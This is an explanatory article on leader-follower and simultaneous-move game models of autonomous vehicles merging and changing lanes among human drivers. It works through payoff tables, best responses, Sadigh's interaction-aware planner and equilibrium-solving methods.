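# Leader-follower and simultaneous-move game models of autonomous vehicles and human drivers

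## What a game model of two interacting vehicles contains

Suppose an autonomous vehicle is merging onto a highway from an on-ramp, and a human driver is a little way behind it in the lane it needs to enter. If the driver slows down, the vehicle can move in ahead. If the driver keeps the same speed, the vehicle has to brake and look for a later gap. The driver's choice also depends on what the vehicle seems about to do, so each has to consider the other's likely action before choosing its own. Game theory, the branch of mathematics that deals with interdependent decisions, treats the vehicle and the driver as two players. Lin and Tian (2025), in *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving*, call the on-ramp merge a classic setting for a two-player model because space is tight and the ramp lane soon ends.

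*Hardware-in-the-Loop Evaluation of Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists two game formulations as the ones in common use for autonomous driving. In a leader-follower game, or Stackelberg game, one player commits to an action first, anticipating how the other will respond. In a simultaneous-move game, or Nash game, each player chooses without seeing the other's choice.

### Predicting first and planning second

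The older approach is a pipeline in which one module forecasts where the other cars will be over the next few seconds, and a second module then finds the best path around the forecast positions. The forecast may extend each car's current velocity or come from a trained model that outputs several possible paths with probabilities. Either way, the forecast is fixed before the planner uses it. *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (Fisac, Bronstein and colleagues, 2018) describes the other cars in such a pipeline as "unalterable moving obstacles".

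In the merge, the forecast is that the driver will continue at the same speed, so every path into the lane ahead of that car ends in a collision. The vehicle slows down, then slows again when the next car arrives and the forecast is the same. If every gap in the traffic is shorter than the planner's safety margin, the vehicle stops at the end of the ramp and may wait there forever, although any of the passing drivers might have made room. Roboticists call this the frozen (or freezing) robot problem.

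*Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) shows that better forecasts of pedestrians' movements are not enough to get a robot through a dense crowd. The robot picks the path with the lowest expected cost, where cost is the length of the path plus penalties for collisions. Even if it knows exactly where every pedestrian will walk, the cost of its best path rises without limit as the crowd grows, because each extra person takes up more of a fixed floor area. Uncertainty raises the cost further by spreading possible collisions over more of the floor. The problem comes from assuming that everyone's path stays the same whatever the robot does. People in real crowds shift to let one another through, and a planner that ignores this never finds the room that would open up. In a study of 488 runs in a university dining hall, a planner without any model of cooperation behaved unsafely more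 than three times as often as Trautman's best cooperative planner.

A dining hall at noon is far more crowded than a highway, so the size of that difference may not carry over to cars. The mechanism still applies, because one full lane is enough to block a merging vehicle. *Open-Loop and Feedback Nash Trajectories for Competitive Racing with iLQGames* (Rowold, Langmann and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from car racing. When a faster opponent approaches from behind, the planner predicts that it will continue straight, so the leading car moves out of its way, where a human racer would stay put or block. For ordinary roads, *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016) describes the behaviour that such planning produces as "defensive and opaque". A later paper from the same group, *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*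 (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018), reports that a vehicle that planned for the driver's reactions was more efficient than one that treated the driver as a moving obstacle.

There are still good reasons to use pipelines. Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, point out that models of one agent at a time take less computation to run and are simpler to train. Such models also match the information a vehicle has on the road, since it has no direct access to other people's intentions. A recent dissertation, *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026), still plans without a model of how others react, though it acknowledges the freezing problem in dense crowds. A game model has to make assumptions about the driver, and those can be wrong. Trautman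 warned that a robot that expects everybody to give way to it would, instead of freezing, be overaggressive and possibly dangerous.

### The parts that both models share

Fisac and colleagues set out the interaction in a notation that serves for both kinds of game. The joint state x(t) collects the physical facts about both cars at time step t. Sadigh (2017), in *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, described each car by four numbers, two for its position, one for its heading and one for its speed, which makes eight for the pair. At each step the vehicle chooses a control u_A(t) and the driver chooses a control u_H(t), with A for autonomous and H for human. A control here consists of a steering input and an acceleration. The dynamics, written f, turn the present state and the two controls into the next state:

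x(t+1) = f(x(t), u_A(t), u_H(t))

The model of how each car moves is ordinary mechanics. In Sadigh's simulator, for instance, a car's speed changes at a rate equal to the acceleration input minus a friction term that grows with speed.

What the players are after enters through the rewards. At every step each player receives a number, r_A for the vehicle and r_H for the driver, and each tries to make its own total as large as possible:

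R_A = Σ r_A(x(t), u_A(t), u_H(t))

R_H = Σ r_H(x(t), u_A(t), u_H(t))

Both sums run from t = 0 to t = N, where N is the planning horizon, or how far ahead a player counts rewards when choosing what to do now. Most models give both players the same horizon. The general formulation in Di and Shi (2020), *A Survey on Autonomous Vehicle Control in the Era of Mixed-Autonomy*, uses a single end time for both.

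Sadigh built the driver's reward as a weighted sum of features: distance from the edges of the road, distance from the middle of the lane, speed compared with the limit, heading along the road, and a collision term that depends on where the other car is. Only the collision term involves both cars, so without it each player could plan alone and there would be no game. A designer can make the players more interdependent by letting r_A depend directly on u_H. For example, Fisac and colleagues mention a penalty on the vehicle for forcing other cars into abrupt manoeuvres.

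This set-up usually assumes that both players observe the whole physical state and that the vehicle has a usable estimate of the driver's reward. The first assumption is mild over a few seconds at close range, but the second is much stronger. In Sadigh's full formulation, neither player knows the other's reward, and she abandoned it as a planning method partly because solving it takes too much computation.

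Planners can't plan a whole journey this way, so they use a receding horizon. The vehicle computes a plan for the next N steps, carries out the first step or first few, observes both cars' positions, and then plans the next N steps from there. If the human driver brakes harder than the model predicted, the next plan starts from the actual gap between the cars.

### Best responses and the two solutions

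A player's best response is the action or plan that gives it the highest reward when the other's action or plan is held fixed. For the driver, facing a plan u_A of the vehicle, it is

BR_H(u_A) = the u_H that maximises R_H(x(0), u_A, u_H)

and the vehicle's best response BR_A(u_H) has the same form with the roles exchanged. A pipeline planner already computes BR_A, with the forecast in place of u_H. It has no BR_H.

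A Nash equilibrium is a pair of plans (û_A, û_H) in which each is a best response to the other: û_A = BR_A(û_H) and û_H = BR_H(û_A). Neither player can do better by changing its own plan alone. In the Stackelberg solution with the vehicle as leader, the vehicle looks through its possible plans, works out the driver's best response to each, and commits to the plan with the best result for itself:

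û_A = the u_A that maximises R_A(x(0), u_A, BR_H(u_A))

The driver then plays BR_H(û_A). The follower's plan is a best response in both solutions. The leader's plan need not be a best response, because the leader compares outcomes after the follower has adjusted, rather than with the follower's plan fixed.

The two games differ in their information structure, meaning what each player is assumed to know about the other's actions when choosing its own. *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving (MAEAD)* (2026), a survey, recommends Nash models where road users adjust to each other, as in merges and roundabouts, and Stackelberg models where there is a clearer order of commitment. But the type of scene does not determine which model to use, since Di and Shi list published merging models of both kinds.

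### A merge in four cells

The smallest useful example leaves out time and physics. The vehicle either merges or waits, and the driver either yields or holds speed. Each cell below gives the vehicle's reward first and the driver's second.

| | Driver yields | Driver holds speed |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle merges | 3, 1 | −10, −10 |
| Vehicle waits | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

Going first is worth 3 and going second 1. If both hang back they lose time for nothing, and if neither does they crash.

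If the driver yields, the vehicle gets 3 by merging and 0 by waiting, so it should merge. If the driver holds speed, the vehicle gets −10 by merging and 1 by waiting, so it should wait. The driver does better to yield if the vehicle merges (1 rather than −10) and to hold speed if it waits (3 rather than 0). The actions in merge/yield and wait/hold are therefore best responses to each other, which makes these two outcomes the pure Nash equilibria. The table alone gives no reason to expect one equilibrium over the other. Sadigh raised the same difficulty about driving games in general.

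Neither player here has a dominant action, one that is best whatever the other does. In their survey, Lin and Tian illustrate a payoff matrix with a merge in which the first car does have one. It gets 2 or 5 for yielding and 1 or 3 for accelerating, depending on the other car's action, and it should yield in either case. They note that such cases are rare in realistic traffic.

The game also has a mixed equilibrium, in which each player chooses at random with probabilities that leave the other indifferent between its two actions. Let q be the probability that the driver yields. Merging gives the vehicle an average reward of 3q − 10(1 − q), and waiting gives it 1 − q. The two are equal when 14q = 11, so q = 11/14. The table is symmetric, so the vehicle must also wait with probability 11/14. Each player therefore goes first with probability 3/14, and they crash with probability (3/14)² = 9/196,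 or about 1 in 22. Both give way with probability 121/196. Each player's average reward is 3/14, less than either would get by agreeing to go second.

The figure 11/14 also explains why the vehicle gets stuck on the ramp. A pipeline planner that forecasts a probability q of yielding, and treats it as independent of the vehicle's own action, will merge only if q is above 11/14, or about 79 per cent. A penalty of 10 is very small for a crash. If the penalty is 1,000, the threshold rises to 1,001/1,004, about 99.7 per cent, which hardly any forecast of human behaviour will reach. So the vehicle waits, the driver has no reason to slow down, and the forecast that the driver would hold speed turns out to be correct. This outcome, wait/hold, is one of the two equilibria. To find the other, the planner would need the probability of yielding *given that the vehicle merges*, and in this table a driver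 who responds to a merge in progress always yields.

Having one player move first removes the ambiguity. If the vehicle leads, it can merge, in which case the driver yields and the vehicle gets 3, or wait, in which case the driver holds speed and the vehicle gets 1. It therefore merges, and the payoffs are (3, 1). If the driver leads, the driver holds speed for the same reason and the vehicle waits, so the payoffs are (1, 3). Each player gets 2 more points by leading than by following, provided that the other player sees the commitment and believes it.

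### A merge by degrees

Real merging has more than two settings. In a second example, a measures how hard the vehicle pushes in, from 0 for staying in its own lane to 1 for the move it would make on an empty road. The number b measures how much the driver gives way, from 0 for not at all. The rewards are

R_A = −(a − 1)² − (a − b)²

R_H = −b² − (a − b)²

The vehicle loses more reward the further it falls short of a full merge, and the driver loses reward by giving way. Both also lose reward when a and b differ. The cars get too close if the vehicle pushes harder than the driver gives way, and the driver slows down unnecessarily if the vehicle doesn't use all the room the driver gives it.

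To find the vehicle's best response, hold b fixed and set the derivative of R_A with respect to a to zero. This gives −2(a − 1) − 2(a − b) = 0, and so

a = (1 + b)/2

For the driver, hold a fixed and differentiate R_H with respect to b. Then −2b + 2(a − b) = 0, and

b = a/2

Both second derivatives equal −4, so these are maxima. If the driver does not give way, the vehicle still pushes in halfway, and if the vehicle pushes in fully, the driver gives way by half. Each player adjusts by half a unit for every unit of change in the other's action, rather than switching abruptly between two actions as in the table. The Nash solution is the pair of actions that satisfies both equations, while a leading vehicle chooses the point on the line b = a/2 that maximizes its own payoff.

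### Fixed plans and strategies that react

Neither example lets a player revise its choice. In a game with several time steps, a player can use an open-loop plan or a feedback strategy. An open-loop plan is a sequence of actions fixed in advance from the starting state. A feedback strategy is a rule that chooses each action based on the current state. The definitions of best response, Nash equilibrium and Stackelberg solution apply to both, but the resulting actions can differ.

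*Contingencies from Observations* (2021) gives the example of a vehicle approaching an intersection where another driver may or may not stop. No fixed sequence of actions (an open-loop plan) both gets the vehicle across quickly and rules out a crash, so the only safe open-loop plan is to wait outside the intersection. With a feedback strategy, the vehicle can move up, watch what the other driver does, and then cross or stop.

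Uncertainty is only part of the reason that open-loop plans and feedback strategies differ. Rowold and colleagues note that the two produce the same path for a single player in a predictable world. With two or more players whose interests are not exactly opposed, they generally produce different paths, even if nothing unforeseen happens. For example, a vehicle might edge towards the lane line before it merges. In an open-loop Nash game, the vehicle takes the driver's whole sequence of actions as given, so if the driver holds speed throughout, edging over gains nothing. In a feedback game, the vehicle takes the driver's rule as given. If the rule is to hold speed while the vehicle is in its own lane and to brake once it is over the line, edging over benefits the vehicle because it makes the driver brake.

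The feedback version is closer to how people drive, but it takes a lot of computation. It must specify an action for every joint state the cars might reach, and a grid with only 20 values for each of the eight numbers in Sadigh's joint state has more than 25 billion points. Many planners therefore compute open-loop plans and correct them by replanning over a receding horizon. Rowold and colleagues count this replanning as a form of feedback, and in one sense it is, because each new plan starts from what the driver has done. But within each round of planning, the vehicle chooses as though neither player could react to anything before the horizon ends.

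## The leader-follower model: planning against the driver's best response

The simplest leader-follower models of traffic treat a lane change as a single decision. Yoo (2012) built a three-player game of this kind for highway driving, and Yoo and Langari (2020) develop one in detail in *A Game-Theoretic Model of Human Driving and Application to Discretionary Lane-Changes*. In their model, a car on a three-lane road can move left, move right or go straight. This car is the leader, and the nearest cars behind it in the adjacent lanes are the followers. The leader is the car that decides first, regardless of which car is physically in front.

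Each player's reward for a lane is the free distance ahead in it, up to the limit of what the driver can see. For a lane change, the model adds a safety term:

d − vT − D

Here d is the distance to the competing car in the target lane, v is the speed at which the two cars are closing, D is the room the manoeuvre needs, and T is how many seconds ahead the driver extrapolates. T gets shorter as an aggressiveness index rises from 0 to 1. Suppose a car has 40 metres free in its own lane and 50 in the next, where another car is 30 metres behind and closing at 8 metres per second. The manoeuvre needs 10 metres. For a cautious driver with T = 4, the safety term is 30 − 32 − 10 = −12, so the new lane's value is 50 − 12 = 38. This is less than the 40 for the current lane, so the driver stays. For an aggressive driver with T = 1, the safety term is +12, so the new lane's value is 62 and the driver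 moves over. Because the followers may change lanes too, the leader works out their best replies to each of its actions and picks the action with the highest payoff given those replies.

*A Stackelberg Game Theoretic Model of Lane-Merging* (Yoo and Langari, 2020) models merging as a leader-follower game between two players with two actions each. The merging car leads and either merges or stays in the ramp lane, and the competing car in the main lane either yields or denies the right of way. If the solution is to stay, the merging car considers the game again, using the positions it predicts if it speeds up or slows down. The result determines which gap it aims for, and so which car it competes with next.

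In the highway lane-change simulations, two aggressive drivers changed lanes sooner than two normal ones and came closer to colliding, while two cautious drivers never changed lanes. Yoo and Langari compared simulated crashes with records from 100 instrumented cars in the United States. The proportions of crashes and near-crashes were similar, but Yoo and Langari do not regard this as a quantitative validation. In their model, each player calculates with its own version of the rewards, so a follower may not respond as the leader predicted.

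Li, Oyler and colleagues (2016) objected in *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Driver and Vehicle Interactions for Verification and Validation* that the Stackelberg highway games of the time covered only one move and were hard to solve with more than three players. The one-move limit matters even with two cars, because a single choice between merging and waiting can't represent a vehicle that edges over, gains some room and then completes the merge.

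### A reply to a whole plan

Sadigh and colleagues replaced the single decision with a trajectory. Their 2016 planner reappears in Sadigh's thesis and in the 2018 paper *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*. Sadigh started with a game in which each player tries to influence the other. She gave it up because of the computation needed to solve it and because people do not work out equilibria in everyday tasks.

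In Sadigh's simpler model, the driver extrapolates the vehicle's actions over the rest of the horizon from what it has done so far, and chooses the best plan against that extrapolation. Sadigh assumes that the extrapolation is correct because the horizon is short. The driver's reply, u_H*(x(0), u_A), is then the best response BR_H to the vehicle's actual plan. One round of planning goes as follows.

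1. The vehicle observes both cars and takes a candidate plan u_A for the next N steps.
2. It solves the driver's problem for that plan and obtains the reply u_H*.
3. It calculates its own reward from the two plans, and finds which small changes to u_A would raise that reward once the driver's reply has changed as well.
4. It adjusts u_A accordingly, solves the driver's problem again, and continues until the reward stops rising.
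5. It carries out the first step of the plan, observes where both cars now are, and starts a new round.

Sadigh describes the two cars together as an underactuated system, the control engineering term for a machine with fewer motors than ways of moving. A crane, for example, has a motor for the trolley but none for the swing of the load, so the operator controls the swing by moving the trolley. Similarly, the vehicle controls u_A directly and u_H only indirectly. Once u_H* replaces the driver's controls, only u_A is left to choose, and the two-player game becomes a one-player planning problem. The crane is easier to handle because a formula gives the motion of the load, whereas the planner has to solve an optimisation problem to predict how the driver will move.

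The model is still a Stackelberg game. The driver maximises a separate reward, and the vehicle solves the leader's problem from the previous section. Sadigh (2020), in *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, describes the method as an approximate solution of the interaction as a leader-follower game. Unlike in the original game, the driver does not try to influence the vehicle's actions. Sadigh acknowledges that such a model of people would not work well in adversarial situations.

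The vehicle also commits less firmly than the leader in a textbook Stackelberg game. The driver in the model responds to all N steps of the plan, but the vehicle carries out only the first before it plans again.

### How the vehicle improves its plan

A change in the vehicle's plan affects its reward directly, and also by changing what the driver does. The chain rule adds up the two effects:

dR_A/du_A = ∂R_A/∂u_A + (∂R_A/∂u_H)(∂u_H*/∂u_A)

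A planner with a fixed forecast would use only the direct effect, ∂R_A/∂u_A. In the product, ∂R_A/∂u_H is how much the vehicle gains or loses when the driver's plan changes, and ∂u_H*/∂u_A is how the driver's plan changes when the vehicle's does. The planner has a formula for R_A and can differentiate it symbolically, but it has no formula for u_H*, which is the result of a search.

Sadigh's solution is to differentiate the condition that the search satisfies. At the driver's best reply, a small change in the driver's plan brings no gain, so

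∂R_H/∂u_H = 0 at u_H = u_H*(x(0), u_A)

This is true for every u_A, so the left-hand side stays at zero as u_A varies. Differentiating it with respect to u_A gives

(∂²R_H/∂u_H²)(∂u_H*/∂u_A) + ∂²R_H/∂u_H∂u_A = 0

and therefore

∂u_H*/∂u_A = −[∂²R_H/∂u_H²]⁻¹ [∂²R_H/∂u_H∂u_A]

The mixed derivative ∂²R_H/∂u_H∂u_A measures how much a change in the vehicle's plan shifts the driver's incentives. The matrix ∂²R_H/∂u_H² measures how steeply the driver's reward falls from its peak. The steeper the fall, the less the driver changes plan for a given shift in incentives. Both matrices are 2N × 2N, because each car has two controls at each of N steps.

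The implicit function theorem gives conditions under which this derivative exists. R_H must have continuous second derivatives near the two plans, its slope with respect to u_H must be zero at the reply, and ∂²R_H/∂u_H² must be invertible. The slope condition can fail when the driver is already braking as hard as the car allows, since the driver might gain from braking harder. Invertibility fails when the peak is flat in some direction. The formula also cannot detect jumps in the driver's best reply, because the derivative looks ordinary on either side of them. A jump can occur when the driver has two very different good replies, such as braking and changing lanes, and a small change in the vehicle's plan reverses which is better.

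The planner passes this gradient to L-BFGS, a standard optimisation method that estimates the reward's curvature from successive gradients. Sadigh describes the resulting planning as close to real time. The search is local, so it finds a plan that no small change would improve, but a very different plan might be better.

### The merge by degrees, with the vehicle leading

The continuous merge from the previous section shows the calculation in one dimension. The vehicle pushes in by a, the driver gives way by b, and the rewards are R_A = −(a − 1)² − (a − b)² and R_H = −b² − (a − b)². The second derivative of R_H with respect to b is −4 and its mixed derivative is 2, so the formula gives db/da = −2/(−4) = 1/2. This matches the slope of the best response b = a/2.

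Suppose the candidate plan is a = 0.7 and the driver responds with b = 0.35. The direct effect of increasing a is −2(0.7 − 1) − 2(0.7 − 0.35) = −0.1, so a planner that took b as fixed would reduce a. The effect through the driver's response is 2(0.7 − 0.35) × 1/2 = +0.35. The total is +0.25, so the leading vehicle increases a.

To find where it stops, substitute b = a/2 into the vehicle's reward:

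R_A = −(a − 1)² − a²/4

The derivative, −2(a − 1) − a/2, is zero at a = 0.8, and the driver replies with b = 0.4. The vehicle's reward is −0.04 − 0.16 = −0.20 and the driver's is −0.16 − 0.16 = −0.32.

A pipeline planner that forecast b = 0 would choose a = 0.5. The driver would actually give way by 0.25, leaving the vehicle with a reward of −0.3125 and the driver with −0.125. Taking the driver's response into account raises the vehicle's reward by 0.1125 and lowers the driver's by 0.195. The vehicle's reward does not include the driver's loss, so the planner does nothing to avoid it.

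### Learning the driver's reward

Everything so far depends on R_H, which Sadigh estimated from recorded driving. The method is inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from behaviour to a reward that would explain it. She wrote the reward at each step as w · φ, where φ lists the features described earlier and w holds a weight for each. People do not drive perfectly, so the method gives every plan some probability, with better plans exponentially more likely:

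P(u_H | x(0), w) = exp(R_H(x(0), u_A, u_H)) / ∫ exp(R_H(x(0), u_A, ũ_H)) dũ_H

The integral in the denominator runs over all the plans ũ_H that the driver might have chosen. The learning algorithm looks for the weights that make the recorded driving most probable. The integral is too hard to calculate exactly, so Sadigh used a version of the method that requires only that the recorded driving be locally optimal, meaning better than similar plans.

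The recordings came from one person in a driving simulator, surrounded by autonomous cars on preset routes. Sadigh found the learned reward good enough to produce sensible plans. But she learned it by modeling the driver as noisy, while the planner uses only the driver's best plan. The overall size of the weights reflects how noisy the driver is. Doubling every weight makes the best plan far more probable relative to the others but doesn't change which plan is best. The planner therefore doesn't use what the recordings showed about the driver's unpredictability.

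### Tests with simulated and human drivers

Sadigh tested whether the vehicle could influence a driver in a chosen way. In the control condition, the vehicle's reward was similar to the learned human reward, so the vehicle aimed to keep its speed up and avoid collisions. In the experimental condition, she added a term to the vehicle's reward for what she wanted the driver to do.

In one scenario, the added term penalised the square of the driver's speed. The vehicle moved in front of the driver's car, anticipating that the driver would brake. In another, the term favoured the driver being further left or right, and the vehicle placed itself across two lanes so that the driver would go around it in the third lane. At an intersection, where the term favoured letting the driver cross first, the vehicle backed up slightly. Sadigh and colleagues stress that nobody programmed these manoeuvres as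 signals.

The planner can use the driver's reactions without such a term. A poster about the work by Sadigh and colleagues contrasts two lane changes. A vehicle that treats the driver as a moving obstacle merges behind the driver's car, while one that models the driver's response merges ahead and predicts that the driver will brake.

Ten people then drove the same three scenarios in a two-dimensional simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. All had held a licence and driven for at least two years. The added term had the intended effect each time:

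| Scenario | Effect on the human drivers | Test result |
|---|---|---|
| Slow the driver down | Lower squared speed | F(1, 160) = 228.54, p < 0.0001 |
| Move the driver left or right | Shift in the intended direction | F(2, 227) = 55.58, p < 0.0001 |
| Let the driver cross first | More drivers crossed first | χ²(1, 129) = 106.41, p < 0.0001 |

The human drivers did not match the simulated driver exactly. In the first scenario, they slowed down but did not follow the speed profile the model predicted. The test statistics are large partly because each person drove many times, so they are better evidence about these ten people than about drivers in general.

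The study also does not settle whether the driver solves anything like the optimisation in the model. A simple rule about keeping a safe distance would predict that people brake when a car cuts in front of them, too. The experiment does show that the planner's model of the driver was accurate enough to predict the direction of the reaction. Sadigh lists other limitations, including the simple simulator, the short horizon and the restriction to one human driver.

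She addressed one of them, the single fixed reward for all drivers, in a further experiment. The vehicle kept a probability for each of two rewards, one for an attentive driver and one for a distracted driver who gives less weight to avoiding collisions. It updated these probabilities after each of the driver's actions. Its own reward included a bonus for reducing its uncertainty, so it had an incentive to nudge towards the driver's lane and observe the response.

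Eight people aged 21 to 26 took part, playing a phone game when they were supposed to be distracted. The vehicle's estimated probability that the driver was attentive averaged 0.66 for attentive drivers and 0.34 for distracted ones. Probing gave more accurate estimates than watching passively. When the driver was distracted, the vehicle moved back into its own lane. Even so, an estimate of 0.34 leaves a lot of uncertainty for a manoeuvre that relies on the other car braking.

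### Replacing the driver's search with conditions

Sadigh's gradient assumes that nothing limits the driver's choice, but a real car has a maximum braking rate and can't pass through other cars. *Interaction-Aware Game-Theoretic Motion Planning for Automated Vehicles using Bi-level Optimization*, by Burger, Fischer and colleagues, includes such limits in its planner. The planner is "bi-level" because the driver's optimisation problem is nested inside the vehicle's.

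Their method replaces the inner search with the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, the usual test for an optimum under constraints. These are equations and inequalities that the driver's best plan satisfies, and they become part of the vehicle's planning problem. The planner then searches for the vehicle's plan and the driver's plan at the same time, and accepts only pairs in which the driver's plan satisfies the conditions.

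The continuous merge shows what the conditions look like. Suppose the driver can give way by at most 0.3. Written as a cost, the driver's problem is to minimise b² + (a − b)² subject to b − 0.3 ≤ 0. The KKT conditions introduce a multiplier μ, which measures how much the driver would gain if the limit were slightly looser:

2b − 2(a − b) + μ = 0

b − 0.3 ≤ 0, μ ≥ 0, μ(b − 0.3) = 0

The last equation, the complementarity condition, allows two possibilities. Either the limit has no effect and μ = 0, which gives b = a/2 as before, or the driver is at the limit and b = 0.3. The driver's reply therefore rises with a until a = 0.6, then stays at 0.3. The vehicle's best plan is now a = 0.65, with b = 0.3, μ = 0.1 and a reward of −0.245. If the vehicle ignored the limit, it would still choose a = 0.8, expecting the driver to give way by 0.4, and its reward would be −0.29.

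Complementarity makes the problem difficult for standard software, because the solution has a corner where the driver reaches the limit. Burger and colleagues relax the condition so that the product need only be close to zero. The KKT conditions also guarantee an optimum only in convex problems, and driving problems are not convex, since passing a car on the left and passing it on the right are separate solutions with a collision between them. The planner therefore uses a simplified version of the driver's problem, with linear constraints and a quadratic objective. This approximation is reliable only for plans near the one it starts from.

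In the simulations, the planner looked 6 seconds ahead in 30 steps. The vehicle's goal was to change lanes in front of a driver who started 10 metres behind. Both were travelling at 10 metres per second, but the driver preferred 15. When the planner optimised only the vehicle's own objective, the vehicle moved over immediately and the driver had to brake.

Burger and colleagues tried two ways of restraining the vehicle. The first gave it a weighted average of both players' costs. With equal weights, the vehicle accelerated past its own preferred speed to get out of the driver's way. With 99 per cent of the weight on the driver, it became as overcautious as a pipeline planner. The second required that the vehicle's plan never make the driver brake harder than 2 metres per second squared. The vehicle then sped up during the lane change, and the driver's braking stayed within the limit. These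 were simulations that assumed a good estimate of the driver's costs, so they show that the method can produce courteous plans, but not whether human drivers would have braked so gently.

### When the driver has two equally good replies

The leader's problem assumes that the driver has one best reply. If there are several, the driver is indifferent between them, but some may be better for the vehicle than others. In the following variation on the earlier table, a driver who holds speed after the merge ends up uncomfortably close behind the vehicle and finds this exactly as bad as slowing down.

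| | Driver yields | Driver holds speed |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle merges | 3, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Vehicle waits | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

If the vehicle waits, the driver holds speed and the vehicle gets 1. If it merges, the driver gets 1 from either response. An optimistic leader assumes that the driver will break the tie in the leader's favour, so it values merging at 3 and merges. A pessimistic leader assumes the opposite, so it values merging at 0 and waits. Game theorists call the optimistic solution the strong Stackelberg solution and the pessimistic one the weak Stackelberg solution.

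Some planners make this choice implicitly. Yoo and Langari judge each of the leader's actions by its worst result over the followers' best replies, which is the pessimistic convention. They then add a rule that a driver who is indifferent between going straight and changing lanes goes straight, which makes the followers' replies unique, so the convention no longer affects the result. The planner of Burger and colleagues is optimistic. It searches over both cars' plans for the best outcome for the vehicle, so if two of the driver's plans pass the test, it picks the one that is better for the vehicle. In Sadigh's planner, the vehicle reacts to whichever reply the search for the driver's plan happens to find.

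Exact ties are rare when rewards come from measurements, but near-ties are more common and cause the same problem. A small error in the estimated reward can reverse the ranking of two replies, so an optimistic vehicle may merge in front of a driver who slightly prefers not to slow down.

### What the model demands

The vehicle has to know the driver's reward, and the leader's solution is sensitive to errors about it. In the continuous merge, suppose the driver's penalty for giving way is three times what the vehicle assumes, so that R_H = −3b² − (a − b)². The driver's reply is then b = a/4. The vehicle still pushes in by 0.8 and expects the driver to give way by 0.4, but the driver gives way by only 0.2, and the vehicle's reward is −0.40 instead of −0.20. The pipeline planner, which forecast b = 0 and chose a = 0.5, would have got −0.39 from the same driver, so a large enough error about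 the driver's reward removes the advantage of modelling the driver's response.

The leader's plan also depends on the driver reliably choosing the best reply. In the four-cell merge, a leading vehicle merges because yielding is the driver's best reply, and it treats that reply as certain. With the crash penalty of 1,000 considered earlier, merging is better only if the probability that the driver yields to a merge is above 1,001/1,003. If more than about one driver in 500 fails to yield, through distraction, stubbornness or a misjudged distance, merging is the wrong choice. Sadigh identifies planning for a range of possible human actions, rather than only the most probable one, as a necessary next step.

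Finally, the model requires the driver to foresee the vehicle's plan, which in the simulations of Burger and colleagues means knowing its next 6 seconds of steering and acceleration. They defend this assumption much as Sadigh does, by saying that people predict well over short times. But a driver who only extrapolates from the vehicle's current motion will not brake for a lane change until it has visibly begun, and by then the vehicle may be relying on room that isn't there. Replanning corrects the error only after the vehicle has started to move over.

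Replanning also makes the plan harder to predict. In the continuous merge, the vehicle pushes in by 0.8 because this makes the driver give way by 0.4. Once the driver has given way, the vehicle's best response is (1 + 0.4)/2 = 0.7, which would raise its reward from −0.20 to −0.18. A vehicle that is free to replan will then push in less, and a driver who expects this has less reason to give way by 0.4.

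## The simultaneous-move model: two plans that are best responses to each other

Once a leading vehicle has eased back from 0.8 to 0.7, the driver needs to give way by only 0.35. The vehicle then eases back a little more, and the adjustments shrink until they reach the Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing only its own action. The simultaneous-move model is solved for this equilibrium directly, without either player committing first.

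Written out over a planning horizon, the model consists of two problems side by side:

the vehicle chooses u_A to maximise R_A(x(0), u_A, u_H)

the driver chooses u_H to maximise R_H(x(0), u_A, u_H)

Both problems are subject to the same dynamics f. Each is an optimal control problem, a search for the sequence of controls that earns the most reward given how the state changes. The solution to the vehicle's problem, u_A, depends on the solution to the driver's problem, u_H, and vice versa. The leader-follower planner handles this circular dependence by nesting one problem inside the other. The simultaneous-move model doesn't nest them, so the vehicle's computer has to find both plans at once. It then carries out its own plan and treats the driver's as a prediction.

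*ALGAMES* (Le Cleac'h, Schwager and Manchester, 2019) requires the cars to keep a minimum distance at every step, as a hard constraint in both players' problems. The plans open to each player then depend on the other's plan, and a solution to such a game is called a generalised Nash equilibrium.

A pure equilibrium, in which neither player randomises, may not exist. Suppose a hostile driver wants to block whichever of two gaps the vehicle aims for, and the vehicle wants the gap that the driver leaves open. Whatever pair of choices they make, one of them would rather switch. *Real-Time Solution-Seeking for Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving via Time-Distributed Iterations* (Liu and Liu, 2026) states that only games with special structure guarantee a pure equilibrium. Still, pure equilibria seem to be common in ordinary merging. *An Efficient Game-Theoretic Planner for Automated Lane Merging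 with Multi-Modal Behavior Understanding* (Zhang, Han and Grammatico, 2023) reports finding one in every merge of a large batch of simulations.

### Taking turns

The most direct method is iterated best response. Guess the driver's plan, find the vehicle's best response to it, find the driver's best response to that, and continue until the plans stop changing. In the continuous merge the best responses are a = (1 + b)/2 for the vehicle and b = a/2 for the driver. Starting from a driver who does not give way at all:

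| Round | Vehicle pushes in (a) | Driver gives way (b) | Distance of b from 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 0 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1/12 |
| 2 | 0.625 | 0.3125 | 1/48 |
| 3 | 0.65625 | 0.328125 | 1/192 |
| Limit | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |

The error shrinks fourfold each round because each player responds in turn, changing their action by half as much as the other changed theirs. At the limit both players get −2/9, or about −0.22, which is slightly worse for the vehicle than the −0.20 it got as leader and much better for the driver than the −0.32 they got as follower.

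Stopping after a fixed number of rounds gives level-k reasoning, which some researchers use as a model of people.

Convergence slows down when the players affect each other more. If the (a − b)² term counts nine times as much in both rewards, each player adjusts by nine tenths of the other's change. The error then falls by only 19 per cent a round, so it takes 22 rounds instead of 4 to shrink to a hundredth of its starting size. Cars affect each other most when they are close together, so the method is slowest when there is the least time to run it. In Liu and Liu's simulation of five cars crossing an intersection, a closely related method needed more rounds while the cars were near the middle.

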